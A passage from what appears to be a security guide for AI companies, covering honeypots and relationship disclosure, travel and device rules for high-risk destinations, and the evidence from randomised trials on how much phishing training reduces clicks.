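Honeypots are probably uncommon against ordinary technology staff, but nobody can say so with much confidence because victims have good reasons to keep quiet. A few AI researchers also have extremely valuable knowledge, so an intelligence service might think one of them worth years of effort. The general course should spend more time on fake recruiters than on honeypots. About twenty minutes on honeypots seems enough, with a longer private conversation for executives and the people with the most access.

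### Suspicion and privacy

Training on honeypots can easily teach staff to suspect Chinese women. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026) reports Trump's complaint that people call any beautiful woman who comes from China a spy. Trump had just pushed for Jensen Huang's return, and Xinhua is Chinese state media, so both had reasons to play down the allegations. But the complaint has some force. Many AI researchers are Chinese or have Chinese partners, and a course that encourages colleagues to suspect them will do harm whether or not it catches a spy. In 2022 the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, after critics said it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent.

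One reply, from Tatlow and Feng, is that most such operations use women because men hold more of the powerful jobs. They add that anecdotal evidence suggests China also sends men. The Stasi's Romeos were men who targeted women, so a course that warned only men about women would not have helped Gast.

The reply about nationality is stronger. *Enough With the Implausible ‘Alice Huang Might Not Be a Spy’ Spin* (Geraghty, 2026) cites Ratcliffe's point that Chinese nationals must share information with their country's intelligence services. Geraghty argues that anyone who reports back to the Chinese government is in effect a spy, even without formal training. Jürgen Kremb, an analyst of Chinese intelligence quoted by Tatlow and Feng, thinks a woman with such access to Jensen Huang could not have refused if the ministry had asked her to help.

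This is a good reason to expect that a sincere partner could come under pressure later, but it does little to identify spies, because the law covers more than a billion people, nearly all of whom will never meet an AI researcher. Partners from other countries can also be pressured, for example through relatives or debts. Priya's rule for strangers covers all these cases if she also keeps the chip numbers from her partner.

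Privacy is harder to reconcile with security. At level 4, RAND recommends that staff disclose relationships that could expose them to coercion. If a company required staff to disclose every relationship, it would create a list of their lovers that blackmailers would want to steal. Employees with the most to hide would also be the least likely to comply. A narrower rule is easier to defend. It would require employees to declare a partner who works for a competitor, customer, supplier or foreign government, and let them decide whether to mention anyone else.

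### Rules about conduct

Staff can learn to respond to what a partner does:

| What the partner does | Possible innocent reason | What the employee should do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps asking about unpublished work | Interest in the employee's day | Keep to the same closed topics as at a conference |
| Wants to use a work device | Convenience | Refuse, and lock the device when leaving the room |
| Wants a job at the company or an introduction to a colleague | Ambition | Declare the relationship and leave the decision to someone else |
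| Insists on keeping the relationship secret | A marriage, a strict family or fear for their safety | Respect their privacy, but don't hide requests for information or favours from the company |
| Sends a file, asks for money or suggests an investment before they have met | A real emergency, occasionally | Send no money, and pass the file to security unopened |
| Threatens to reveal something | None | Keep the messages, hand over nothing and ask for help at once |

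The rules apply regardless of the partner's sex or nationality. As with strangers at a conference, any one of the first four signs means little by itself, but several together are worth raising with the security team, as is a request repeated after a refusal.

Priya can also talk about work at home. She can tell her partner that a failed experiment ruined her week, as long as she doesn't explain what the experiment was.

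In training, staff could read invented exchanges of messages and mark the first request in each. The examples should include men and women, same-sex couples and partners from the employee's own country. The company should never test its staff with a fake seduction, because that would be humiliating and might amount to harassment, and few people would then confide in the security team. If staff raise a serious concern about a real partner, the company should take it to the FBI rather than have its own security team follow the partner.

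### How disclosure weakens a blackmailer

Suppose Sam, who is married, spends a night with someone he meets at a conference. A week later he receives photographs and a request for the company's internal telephone list. He is afraid of losing his marriage and his job, and handing over the list seems minor by comparison.

If Sam sends it, the blackmailer has something worse to threaten him with, because Sam has now betrayed his employer. The next request will be bigger, and each favour makes it harder to confess, so his best chance to stop is before the first one.

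Sam is much more likely to take that chance if he already knows that the company won't sack him for the affair or tell his wife. The threat to his job then loses its force, and he has someone to help him deal with the police and find a lawyer. The blackmailer can still send his wife the photographs, but would then lose the main threat and gain no secrets.

For decades the US government denied security clearances to gay people, partly on the theory that blackmailers could exploit them. But the policy itself gave blackmailers a threat, since exposure could end a career. In 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies to stop denying clearances solely because of sexual orientation.

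A company should name one or two people outside Sam's chain of command, and perhaps an outside lawyer, whom he can tell about the relationship. It should promise not to punish him for the relationship and to treat him leniently if he has already given away something small. It can't promise to ignore a serious leak or a crime, and it should say so beforehand. If Sam learns of the exception only after he has confessed, other employees are unlikely to come forward.

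Executives also need someone they can tell about a relationship, such as a designated board member. Ratcliffe said Jensen Huang should have disclosed his, according to Republic World's *CIA Chief Flags China's Intelligence Links In Nvidia Chip Controversy* (2026). But employees saw Huang lose his job after admitting the relationship to the board. He was back within two weeks with the president's support, which an engineer can't count on. The company therefore has to explain in advance how it would treat an ordinary employee who discloses a relationship.

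The promise of confidentiality also has to last. According to *Declassified FBI docs reveal Swalwell had sex with 'Fang Fang' multiple times* (Schemmel, 2026), newly declassified FBI records revealed in August 2026 that Eric Swalwell, a former congressman, had told agents about his physical relationship with a suspected Chinese operative. A company's files can leak or end up in court, so whoever hears Sam's account should record the threat and the blackmailer's demands but leave out the details of the night.

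## Setting travel and device rules for high-risk destinations

The KGB trapped John Vassall on its home ground in Moscow, and a foreign intelligence service has the same advantage over an AI researcher who visits its country. Border officers can ask her to unlock her laptop, then take it into another room. The service may be able to monitor the hotel's network or copy the laptop's contents while she is at dinner. She is also tired, far from her colleagues and easy to find, which helps someone like Tomas.

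She can learn about all this in a course, but training can't protect the files on a laptop that an officer has taken. Travel rules therefore deal mainly with what she carries and what her accounts can access.

### What border officers can demand

Staff of US companies return through the US border, where officers have wide powers over phones and laptops. US Customs and Border Protection's *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026) sets out the rules the agency has followed since 1 January 2026 for people entering or leaving the country.

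In a basic search, an officer looks through the device and needs no suspicion. In an advanced search, the officer connects equipment to copy or analyse the contents. An advanced search requires a supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion of a violation or a national security concern. If the officer connects equipment only to get past a password, the search counts as basic.

Travellers must present their devices in a condition that allows inspection, and officers may ask for the passcode. If officers can't get into a device, they can keep it, ordinarily for up to five days, though managers can extend this. Officers must treat business information as confidential, and they may not deliberately use the device to open files stored only online.

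The directive also lists export-controlled information and the theft of proprietary information among the things searches can uncover. An engineer who flies out with her employer's code on her laptop may have to explain why she has it.

The consequences of refusing to unlock a device at the US border depend on the traveler's immigration status. *美國邊境電子裝置搜查的件數與出國前的判斷* (2026), a Chinese-language digest, relays CBP's position that it won't turn away US citizens solely because it can't inspect a device, although it may keep the device. CBP can consider a foreign visitor's refusal when deciding whether to admit them. Green card holders may face questions about their residence status.

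The courts have not settled how far these powers go. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Alisigwe* that officers can search a phone by hand without a warrant or any suspicion. Laperruque (2026), in *Circuit Court Ruling on Border Searches Deals Serious Blow to Privacy Rights*, objects that a rule suited to ships and suitcases makes little sense for phones. Appeals courts disagree about whether forensic searches need reasonable suspicion, so for now the rules depend partly on which airport a traveler uses. *Anibowei v. Blanche Petition for Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court whether officers can search a phone without a warrant at all.

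Such searches are rare but increasing. CBP carried out 55,318 in the 2025 fiscal year, affecting about 0.01% of international travellers, according to BGR's *5 New Devices CBP Can Search When Entering The US*. At that rate, a company whose staff crossed the border 2,000 times a year would expect about one search every five years, if its staff were typical travellers. *US border device search figures and the unlock decision before travel* (2026) reports a 32% rise in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, to 47,517 basic and 4,564 advanced searches.

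A 2019 UK law lets police at ports and airports question and search travellers, without suspicion, to find out whether they are involved in hostile activity for a foreign state. Refusing to give a passcode can be a crime. In 2017 a London court convicted Muhammad Rabbani of withholding his passwords at Heathrow, under a terrorism law that gives police a similar power.

In China, rules in force since July 2024 let state security officers anywhere in the country inspect people's electronic devices, on the spot in urgent cases. The Ministry of State Security has denied that it will check every arriving traveller's phone. A company's lawyers should check the current law before each high-risk trip, and nobody should assume that other countries share the American limit on opening online files.

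### Which dangers have the best evidence

Border searches are the best-documented danger because U.S. Customs and Border Protection counts them. But a search isn't necessarily a theft, and the recruiters and fake consultants described earlier are probably a greater threat to secrets.

The next best evidence concerns tampering with confiscated devices, and the clearest cases come from Russia. Citizen Lab's *Something to Remember Us By* (2024) describes a programmer whom the authorities beat and accused of sending money to Ukraine. When they returned his phone, it contained spyware that could track his location, record calls and keystrokes, and read encrypted messages. Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist's Phone With Cellebrite* found that someone had used a forensic tool on another man's iPhone in June 2021, while Russian authorities held it. He first met the researchers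 who discovered this in autumn 2025. Both men had been in Russian custody, so the cases prove that officials can tamper with confiscated devices but don't show how often this happens to conference visitors.

Travellers should not install anything to get online, and should send all their traffic through the company's encrypted connection, because hackers can use local networks to infect their devices. Microsoft's *Frozen in transit* (2025) reports that in February 2025 Russian state hackers were using internet providers in Moscow to infect devices at foreign embassies. Nextgov's *Russian hackers target local internet to spy on embassies in Moscow* (2025) explains that they sent diplomats' devices to a fake login page made to look like the ones in hotels and airports. In 2014 the security firm Kaspersky described hackers who offered fake software updates to executives on hotel networks in Asia.

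There are fewer public cases of spies copying data from laptops in hotel rooms, but this is weak reassurance because a competent spy would leave no trace.

Malicious charging ports are the threat with the least evidence. The FCC, the US communications regulator, knows of no confirmed case, according to a statement quoted by Ask Dave Taylor. The FBI warned about these ports in 2023, but it explained that the warning was a standard public notice based on older FCC advice, according to Krebs on Security (2023).

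In *ChoiceJacking*, Draschbacher, Maar and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the attack by building a charger that could approve its own request for a phone's data. The phone's screen has to be unlocked (heise online, *ChoiceJacking*), and Apple and Google have since added protections (Tom's Guide, *New ChoiceJacking attack lets hackers steal data from your phone*). Carrying your own charger is easy, so the course should cover that advice in one sentence and spend several minutes on the fake login page.

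### Rating the trip

The company should rate the destination by criteria that staff can read:

| Criterion | Ordinary | Raised | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device searches | Officers need suspicion | No suspicion needed, but published limits apply | No limits that a visitor could enforce |
| Interest in the company's technology | No known attempts to steal it | Credible accusations of stealing similar technology | Known attempts against AI companies |
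| Tampering and interception | No public cases | Old or disputed cases | Recent documented cases |
| Safety of the traveller | Free to leave, with consular help | Occasional unexplained questioning | Arbitrary detention or bans on leaving |

A destination's overall rating should be its worst rating on any criterion, because an average would let a helpful consulate offset a record of planting spyware. Staff may be surprised that the US and the UK both get a raised rating under the first criterion, but this follows from the law.

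Travel rules should depend as much on the traveller's access as on the destination. A recruiter who can't open the code may need only a clean phone to visit a high-risk country. Someone who can reach model weights should normally speak by video instead of travelling, or let a colleague with less access go.

### Priya's trip

Six weeks before a conference, Priya gets an invitation to speak in a country her company rates as high-risk. She can read the training code but can't access the model weights. The organisers won't accept a video talk, and she hopes to meet two people the company would like to hire, so her manager and the security team agree that she can go.

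A week before she leaves, the security team lends her a laptop and a phone, both newly reset and updated. The laptop holds her slides, some published papers and her bookings, but no code, saved passwords or old messages. Her normal account stays closed until she is back and the team has finished its checks. A temporary account gives her email and one folder, and the team switches it on only when she calls from the hotel. Her hardware login key works only with that account.

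She leaves her own phone at home and gives her family the loaner's number. Staff will probably resist this rule most, but a private phone may contain years of chats with colleagues, which a clean laptop doesn't protect.

She and the security team also agree on a plan for the border. She will turn off both devices before she gets there. If an officer asks her to unlock the laptop, she will explain that it belongs to her employer, unlock it, and ask for a receipt if the officer keeps it. She won't lie or delete anything in front of him. A nearly empty laptop can look suspicious, so she carries a letter explaining that the company lends one to everyone who makes such a trip.

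The company doesn't ask her to refuse, because she could be detained or sent home, and refusing would protect only a set of slides. If she had brought her usual laptop, she would have had to choose between her own safety and protecting her employer's code.

At the airport, an officer takes the unlocked laptop away for 40 minutes. At 500 megabytes a second, he could copy 1.2 terabytes in that time, more than many laptops hold. The loss depends on which laptop she brought:

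| What he could get | Usual laptop | Loaner |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Training code, design documents, notes on failed experiments | Slides, published papers, bookings |
| Messages | Two years of email and chats | None |
| Logins | Open sessions, saved passwords and keys | One account, still switched off |
| Colleagues' details | The staff directory and travel plans | None |
| What the company must do next | Treat the code as stolen and replace every login | Close one account and withdraw the laptop |

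Disk encryption would protect the usual laptop fairly well from a thief who found it switched off, but not once Priya has typed in the passcode.

She calls the security team on the loaner phone, which never left her pocket, and doesn't turn the laptop on again. The team emails her slides to the organisers, and she gives the talk from their computer.

On her first day back, Priya hands in both devices before either connects to the company's network. She tells the security team about the search and about anyone who seemed too interested in her work. The team closes the temporary account, and she changes every password she typed during the trip, including those for personal accounts.

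A specialist copies the laptop's disk before anyone wipes it, because wiping would destroy evidence of tampering. The company then retires the laptop, since some malware can survive a fresh installation of the operating system, and a clean inspection wouldn't prove the machine was safe. The phone only needs a reset before the next traveller borrows it.

### Travel limits already in use

China has gone furthest in restricting travel by AI staff. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to stay away from the US. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the US might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. GZERO Media (2025) describes the instruction as advice from local officials,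 not a formal ban.

Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that by May 2026, people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had to get official approval before any trip abroad. In September the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives. 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the families of all restricted staff need approval. All of this comes from unnamed sources, but three rounds of reports describe steadily tighter limits.

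Western practice is milder. Many US universities lend clean laptops to staff who visit countries such as China and Russia. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the European Commission was giving disposable phones and basic laptops to some officials travelling to the US. The Commission confirmed that it had updated its travel advice but disputed the part about disposable phones.

The leading US AI companies have published little about their travel rules. RAND recommends travel approval only at level 4 of its five security levels. Loaner laptops are worth having well before level 4 because they are cheap and also protect against ordinary theft.

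### What the rules cost

Priya can't work on the training code during her trip, and may lose another day while the security team finishes its checks. This is tolerable for a conference. An engineer who spends a month abroad each year would lose far more time, and might do better with a restricted account that can run experiments but can't download code.

Staff who find the rules too slow will work around them, perhaps by emailing documents to a private account, bringing their own phone, or borrowing a colleague's login. Any of these can expose more than the loaner protects. The company should keep a few loaners ready for same-day collection. It should also ask returning travellers what they needed to do but couldn't, and not penalise them for their answers. If several people had to find another way to read their work calendar, the restricted account should include a calendar.

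These rules affect staff with family abroad the most. A researcher whose parents live in a high-risk country may go through the whole procedure twice a year, while most colleagues never do. If she isn't a US citizen, she is also more likely to have her devices searched at the US border, since citizens accounted for only about a quarter of those searches (13,590) in fiscal 2025.

The rules should therefore depend on access and destination, never on nationality. For private trips, the company can require employees to leave work devices at home and can suspend their sensitive access, but it shouldn't decide whether they may visit family. Managers shouldn't count the lost access against them at their next review. A company that makes family visits too difficult will lose employees or lead them to travel without telling anyone. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд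 із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays Bloomberg's similar warning that China's limits on foreign travel may push ambitious specialists to leave the country early in their careers.

For some employees, legal advice before a trip matters more than device precautions. Since 15 September 2026, China has been able to stop its citizens from leaving if they have broken its technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It is unclear whether the authorities would use this power against a Chinese citizen who works for an American AI company and goes home for a holiday. The company should pay for such an employee to consult an independent lawyer before booking the flight.

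## Deciding how much to expect from phishing training

Advice about fake recruiters, dinner companions and hotel login pages works only if employees remember it at the right moment, whereas a loaner laptop protects a company's secrets even if they forget all their training. It is hard to say how often they remember the advice, because researchers have thoroughly tested training only against phishing emails.

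In these tests, an employer sends its own staff harmless imitations of phishing messages, known as simulated phishing. The usual measure is the click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link. Someone who clicks may immediately see a short lesson on phishing, known as embedded training.

To find out whether the lesson helps, researchers need a control group of similar employees who don't receive it. The most reliable trials assign people to groups at random, so that one group isn't more careful than the other at the start.

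### A small benefit in San Diego

In 2023 UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. Each employee got one email a month for eight months, and ten different emails were used in all. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*.

The provider divided its staff at random into five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked saw an error page that didn't mention phishing. The other four groups each got a different lesson, and these are their click rates if all ten emails count equally:

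| What people saw after clicking | Average click rate | Share of lessons completed |
|---|---|---|
| An error page | 13.8% | No lesson |
| A page of general tips | 12.2% | 32.6% |
| A general question-and-answer exercise | 11.9% | 15.6% |
| A page about the email they had clicked on | 12.0% | 24.2% |
| An exercise about the email they had clicked on | 12.1% | 23.5% |

On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The table shows that the figure people often quote as "1.7%" is this difference in percentage points, not a 1.7% reduction from the original rate. For every 1,000 emails, untrained staff clicked on about 138 and trained staff on about 120. After adjusting for differences such as which emails people received, the researchers found that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, so the benefit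 was probably real but small.

The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about a suspended Outlook account, but 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, including hundreds who avoided the first seven emails but clicked on the eighth.

The lessons achieved so little partly because most people didn't read them. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24%. People seeing a lesson for the first time were no more likely to finish it, so fatigue from repeated lessons alone doesn't explain the low completion rate.

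People who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who had been offered an exercise but hadn't finished one. The exercise may not have caused this difference, because people weren't randomly assigned to finish. Someone who stops work to answer every question about phishing is probably more careful than average already, and might have clicked less without the exercise. The result therefore doesn't show that a company would reduce clicks by making everyone finish.

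Ho and colleagues have a partial answer to this. If the carefulness of those who finished the training explained the whole result, people who completed a page of tips should also have done better, and they didn't. But the exercise may have picked out more careful people than the page of tips did, because it required an answer to every question, while the page took only a scroll and a click on a button. The researchers leave open whether the benefit would extend to everyone else.

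The same trial gives some evidence on annual courses. Every employee had to take an online security course once a year, but on different dates, so the researchers could compare people by how recently they had taken it. People who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue to repeat it. They should have clicked less if the course had helped and the effect had worn off over the year. This is weaker evidence than the random comparison, because no group was exempt from the course. It can't rule out a benefit that lasts more than a year, though earlier studies of such courses make one unlikely because participants' scores on security quizzes usually fell back within months.

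### The lesson or the reminder

*Phishing in Organizations* (2022), by Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun of ETH Zurich, found that embedded training could even do harm. For the study, a large company with logistics, finance and transport businesses sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees between July 2019 and October 2020. Half the employees saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password on the fake site, while the other half saw no training.

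The half with training clicked 3,593 times (about 6.1% of emails), and the half without it clicked 3,087 times (about 5.2%). The trained half also did more of the dangerous things the training was supposed to prevent.

One possible explanation is that the training page reassured some employees. In a survey after the trial, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% took it as a sign that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought that the company had just blocked a real attack. This explanation is tentative because only 151 people completed the survey, and not all of them had seen the page.

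The same trial also tested a short warning banner above the suspicious emails, which reduced clicks by almost two-thirds, from 3,964 to 1,427 in groups of equal size. This probably overstates how well banners would work in practice, because only simulated emails carried them and staff may have learned that a banner meant a test. Even so, no form of training in any of these trials reduced clicks nearly as much across a whole workforce.

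ETH Zurich researchers then tried to separate the effect of the lesson from that of being reminded about phishing. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. Some of those who entered a password saw a training page. Others saw no lesson, but the next morning they and their manager got an email warning that a second mistake would mean compulsory training. Those in the control group never learned that they had failed a test.

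Among people who entered a password at least once, 7.9% of the control group entered one all three times, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the training page and 1.5% of those who got only the warning. The researchers concluded that the reduction comes from the reminder and that the content of the lesson adds little.

These percentages represent about ten people, one person and two people, so the comparison is fragile. Interviews with 25 employees make the conclusion more convincing. Most of those who had seen the training page closed it as soon as they realised they had failed a test. The few who read it said they already knew the advice, although they had fallen for all three emails. They blamed the number of emails they had to get through, and several said the regular reminders were what helped them.

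If people already know the rules, forcing them to read the rules again shouldn't help much. The company made training compulsory for people in the warning group who failed twice, with no detectable benefit. But only about 20 people in the main group that the researchers examined had failed twice, so the researchers could have detected only a very large effect. Telling staff about their mistake and sending them to the training page the next morning worked about as well as showing them the page immediately.

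### The best evidence in favour of training

In *Phishing feedback*, Bender, Horn and colleagues (2024) found the largest benefit of any of these randomised trials. They sent a simulated phishing email to about 11,000 employees of a health company in Florida, and a second one two weeks later. Of those who fell for the first email, half immediately saw a message that explained their mistake and gave tips, while the other half saw nothing.

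Half of the people who saw nothing fell for the second email, compared with 40% of those who saw the message. The researchers also tested people who had ignored the first email without reporting it. A week later, half of them got a note congratulating them on not falling for it and asking them to report such emails in future. Of those who got the note, 20% fell for the second email, compared with 22% of those who didn't.

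A reduction of ten percentage points is impressive, but it applies only to people who fell for the first email, who made up about 9% of the total. Another 80% or so had ignored it. If the company had given feedback to everyone in both groups, the reduction across the whole workforce would have been about 2.5 percentage points:

0.09 × 10 + 0.80 × 2 = 2.5

This is close to San Diego's 1.7. The trial also tested people only once after the feedback, so it can't show whether the benefit lasted for a third week.

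The time between emails may explain much of the disagreement between the four trials:

| Trial | Usual time between emails | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues | Two weeks | Fewer people fell for the second email |
| Lain and colleagues, 2024 | At least two weeks | Fewer people entered their password every time |
| Ho and colleagues | One month | Slightly fewer clicks |
| Lain and colleagues, 2022 | About two months | Slightly more clicks |

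This pattern would make sense if training mostly makes people more alert for a few weeks, which is how Lain and colleagues suggest explaining the studies that found no benefit. The trials also differed in their staff, emails and lessons, so the four results in the table can't prove this explanation. But it fits the advice to rehearse shortly before a conference instead of months earlier, and a two-minute reminder takes much less staff time than an hour-long course.

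Punishment may have a stronger effect than a reminder. Bender and colleagues describe an earlier experiment at a manufacturing company. People who fell for a simulated phishing email got a visit from the security team, temporarily lost access to the internal network, had to explain themselves in writing, and learned that their performance review might suffer. This lowered the share who fell for a second email by 25 percentage points. An AI company should not copy this approach, because Sam won't report a malicious coding test to a security team that punishes people for mistakes.

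### Two studies that prove less than they seem to

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) repeated the test at an American financial technology firm, which is a closer match for an AI company than a hospital is. The 12,511 participants watched training videos, watched the videos and did interactive exercises, or had no training before the test. Each then received one simulated phishing email within three months.

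The click rate was 10.6% for people who only watched the videos, 10.4% for those who also did exercises, and 9.8% for the control group. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The title overstates this evidence. The firm had to train most employees that year to meet legal requirements, which left only 462 people in the control group. With a group that small, the results are compatible with anything from a benefit of about two percentage points to a harm of more than three. San Diego's small benefit is within that range, so the two trials don't contradict each other.

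Trained staff also seemed to do better than the control group on the hardest emails, though worse on the easiest. If training does help with hard emails, that would matter to an AI company, whose attackers write their messages carefully. But probably fewer than 200 people in the control group got a hard email, and each got only one, so another trial would have to confirm the result.

The most encouraging numbers come from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), which followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies owned by the same European group throughout 2024. Staff received about one simulated phishing email a month, up to ten in total, and anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before going back to work. The failure rate, which counted actions such as opening attachments and submitting information, fell from 8.5% in January to an average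 of 4.2% in the last three months.

The study had no untrained control group, so the rate without the courses is unknown. The emails also changed from month to month. A fake notification from Jira, a program for tracking work, fooled 36% of recipients, while a fake parcel notice fooled nobody. The lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday and not reading their email.

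The researchers also report that about 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another, and treat this as a sign that the feedback worked. But most people would avoid a second mistake even if they learned nothing from the first. The average failure rate over the year was 5.1%, so someone with that risk who made a mistake and had five more emails to come would have a 0.949⁵, or about 77%, chance of getting through all five.

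During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the failures. This is some evidence that the programme works, because they had received less training than their colleagues. However, they also knew less about what a normal message from their employer looked like, which could explain the difference equally well. Either way, an AI company should train new staff in their first weeks instead of waiting for the next annual course.

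### Why other studies look more positive

The best available meta-analysis, *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024), combines the results of 69 studies of security training in general, including phishing. It reports effects as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by how much individuals typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

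Training had a large effect on knowledge and attitudes (*d* = 1.02). Its effect on behaviour was smaller (*d* = 0.36), with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be zero. Many studies measured only knowledge, attitudes or intentions, which are easier to improve. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *the way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, 48 studies measured these outcomes and 33 measured behaviour, and some of those 33 relied on self-reports. A company that judges its course by a quiz at the end will therefore probably overestimate how well it works.

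Laboratory studies have a similar weakness. Volunteers know they are there to learn about security, and in one experiment they spent 15 minutes on the training, while the typical employee in San Diego spent less than ten seconds. Volunteers also often take the test straight after the lesson, before they can forget it. Such studies may correctly show what training can do for people who pay attention, but they don't show how much it will help busy employees.

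Before-and-after comparisons can mislead even when they involve real employees at work. If San Diego had sent the holiday policy email first and the Outlook email last, its click rate would have fallen from 31% to 2% without any training. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) explain in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* that an employer's own records introduce another bias when only people who click get the lesson.

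How much training appears to help also depends on what a study measures. In the 2024 trial by Lain and colleagues, the training page made no significant difference to how often people clicked, but it did reduce how often they entered their passwords. For a company that worries mainly about stolen passwords, password entry is the more useful measure.

Companies that sell training have an interest in good results, and they can often get them honestly, because a customer who wants a low click rate can choose easy emails. Rozema and Davis found that people clicked on hard emails about twice as often as on easy ones. Vendors also make mistakes when they discuss independent research. Proofpoint, whose platform San Diego used for the trial, described the 1.7% figure as the effect of annual training, but it was the effect of the lessons people saw after clicking. The trial found no benefit from the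 annual course.

Some independent studies do find that phishing training helps, and a buyer shouldn't dismiss every vendor's figures. A buyer should ask the vendor whether there was an untrained group, whether people were assigned to it at random, and whether both groups got the same emails. If any answer is no, the improvement the vendor reports may have nothing to do with the training.

### Nine targets

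Most attackers need only one person to make a mistake. The SugarGh0st emails seemed to target fewer than ten people, so suppose an attacker writes to nine employees of an AI company, each with a 12.5% chance of clicking. That rate is realistic for ordinary simulated phishing, since Hydari and colleagues recorded an average of 12.47% over 17 campaigns at a large research university.

Each person has an 87.5% chance of not clicking. The chance that all nine avoid it is 0.875 multiplied by itself nine times, or about 30%. The chance that at least one clicks is the remainder:

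1 − 0.875⁹ ≈ 70%

If training achieves what it did in San Diego, the click rate falls by 1.7 percentage points to 10.8%:

1 − 0.892⁹ ≈ 64%

The attacker still succeeds in getting a click about two times in three. The table shows how low the click rate would have to go before nine people were a difficult target:

| Click rate | Chance that at least one of nine people clicks |
|---|---|
| 30.8%, San Diego's most successful email | 96% |
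| 12.5% | 70% |
| 10.8%, after a reduction like San Diego's | 64% |
| 6.25%, half the original rate | 44% |
| 1.2% | 10% |

Even if training halved the click rate, as Tóth and colleagues believe theirs did, the attacker would still get a click in more than four attempts out of ten. With 50 targets, the chance of at least one click is above 99% whether the click rate is 12.5% or 10.8%.

The calculation assumes that the nine people are equally likely to click and decide independently, but neither is quite true. They may all receive the same email, and a convincing one makes each of them more likely to click. Suppose half of an attacker's emails are poor, with a click rate of 2%, and half are good, with a rate of 23%. The average is still 12.5%, but the chance of at least one click falls to about 54%. Colleagues who sit together may also warn each other, which lowers the chance further.

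Other simplifications make the estimate too low or too high. The 12.5% comes from emails written for thousands of university employees, and an email written for nine AI experts might well get a higher click rate. But a click often isn't enough for the attacker. In the university campaigns that asked for a password, only about 3% of recipients gave one. At that rate, the chance of getting a password from at least one of nine people is about 24%.

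A company can reasonably expect training to lower the click rate across its workforce by one to three percentage points, and only if reminders come roughly monthly or more often. The 2022 trial suggests that even this isn't guaranteed. The reduction is still worth having if the training takes a few minutes. An annual course that takes an hour is harder to justify as protection against phishing, though regulators or insurers may require one. A company should set up its accounts on the assumption that somebody will click.

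### What nobody has tested

None of these trials studied AI researchers. The participants worked in hospitals, logistics, finance, media and similar fields, and Lain and colleagues say it is unclear whether their 2022 findings apply to companies full of software engineers. In that trial, office staff who used computers all day were not significantly less likely to click than staff who rarely used one. Engineers may notice a strange web address more quickly, but a company shouldn't assume that technical people are safe.

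The trials also tested single messages from strangers or supposed departments, mostly written for the whole workforce. Nobody spent two months winning an employee's trust before sending a link, the way Tomas did with Priya. Phishing lessons teach people to look for odd senders and unexpected requests, so Priya could pass every monthly test and still enter her password when Tomas sent his link. The trials also didn't set out to test messages that an AI system had written for a particular person.

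None of the trials covered approaches outside email, such as a call, a LinkedIn message, a coding test or a conversation over dinner. The nearest evidence is from CREST, which reported that campaigns against telephone-based deception had a short-lived effect, similar to the pattern in the email trials.

Training might do more good against these other approaches. The Swiss employees gained little from a lesson on phishing because they had already heard what it taught. Many engineers may not know that opening a project in a code editor can infect their computer, or that a wrong guess about chip numbers can be deliberate. People can't act on a danger they have never heard of, so a first lesson on these subjects could plausibly change more than a tenth lesson on suspicious links. This remains uncertain because the meta-analysis shows that people often learn something without changing their behavior.

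An AI company could test a new lesson by giving it to half its engineers, chosen at random, a few months before the rest. Most companies are too small to get a clear answer this way. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,100 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. With a single email per person, a company would need roughly 8,000 in each group to detect the 1.7-point difference found in San Diego, so a laboratory with 2,000 employees could run the experiment perfectly and still not learn whether its training had worked.

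## Running simulated attacks and reading the results

A company with 2,000 employees may be unable to measure a small benefit from training, but it can still use simulated attacks to learn which pretexts its staff find most convincing, or whether its help desk would reset a password for a stranger.

### Planning the exercise

The company should decide what question a simulated attack is meant to answer before running it. SoS-VO's *Businesses Are Too Often 'Seduced' by the Attractive Lure of Phishing Tests* relays a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (a different body from the American NCSC) that most phishing tests rarely give an objective measure of an organisation's defences, and that a test works only if it is designed to answer a specific question.

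If Sam's company wants to know whether engineers would enter their passwords on a fake page for reserving computing time, it should send the message to engineers and count passwords entered rather than clicks. To compare new and long-serving staff instead, it would need similar numbers of each. NPSA's *Don't Take the Bait* (2017), a British government guide, suggests grouping staff by length of service, such as under one year, one to four years, and five years or more.

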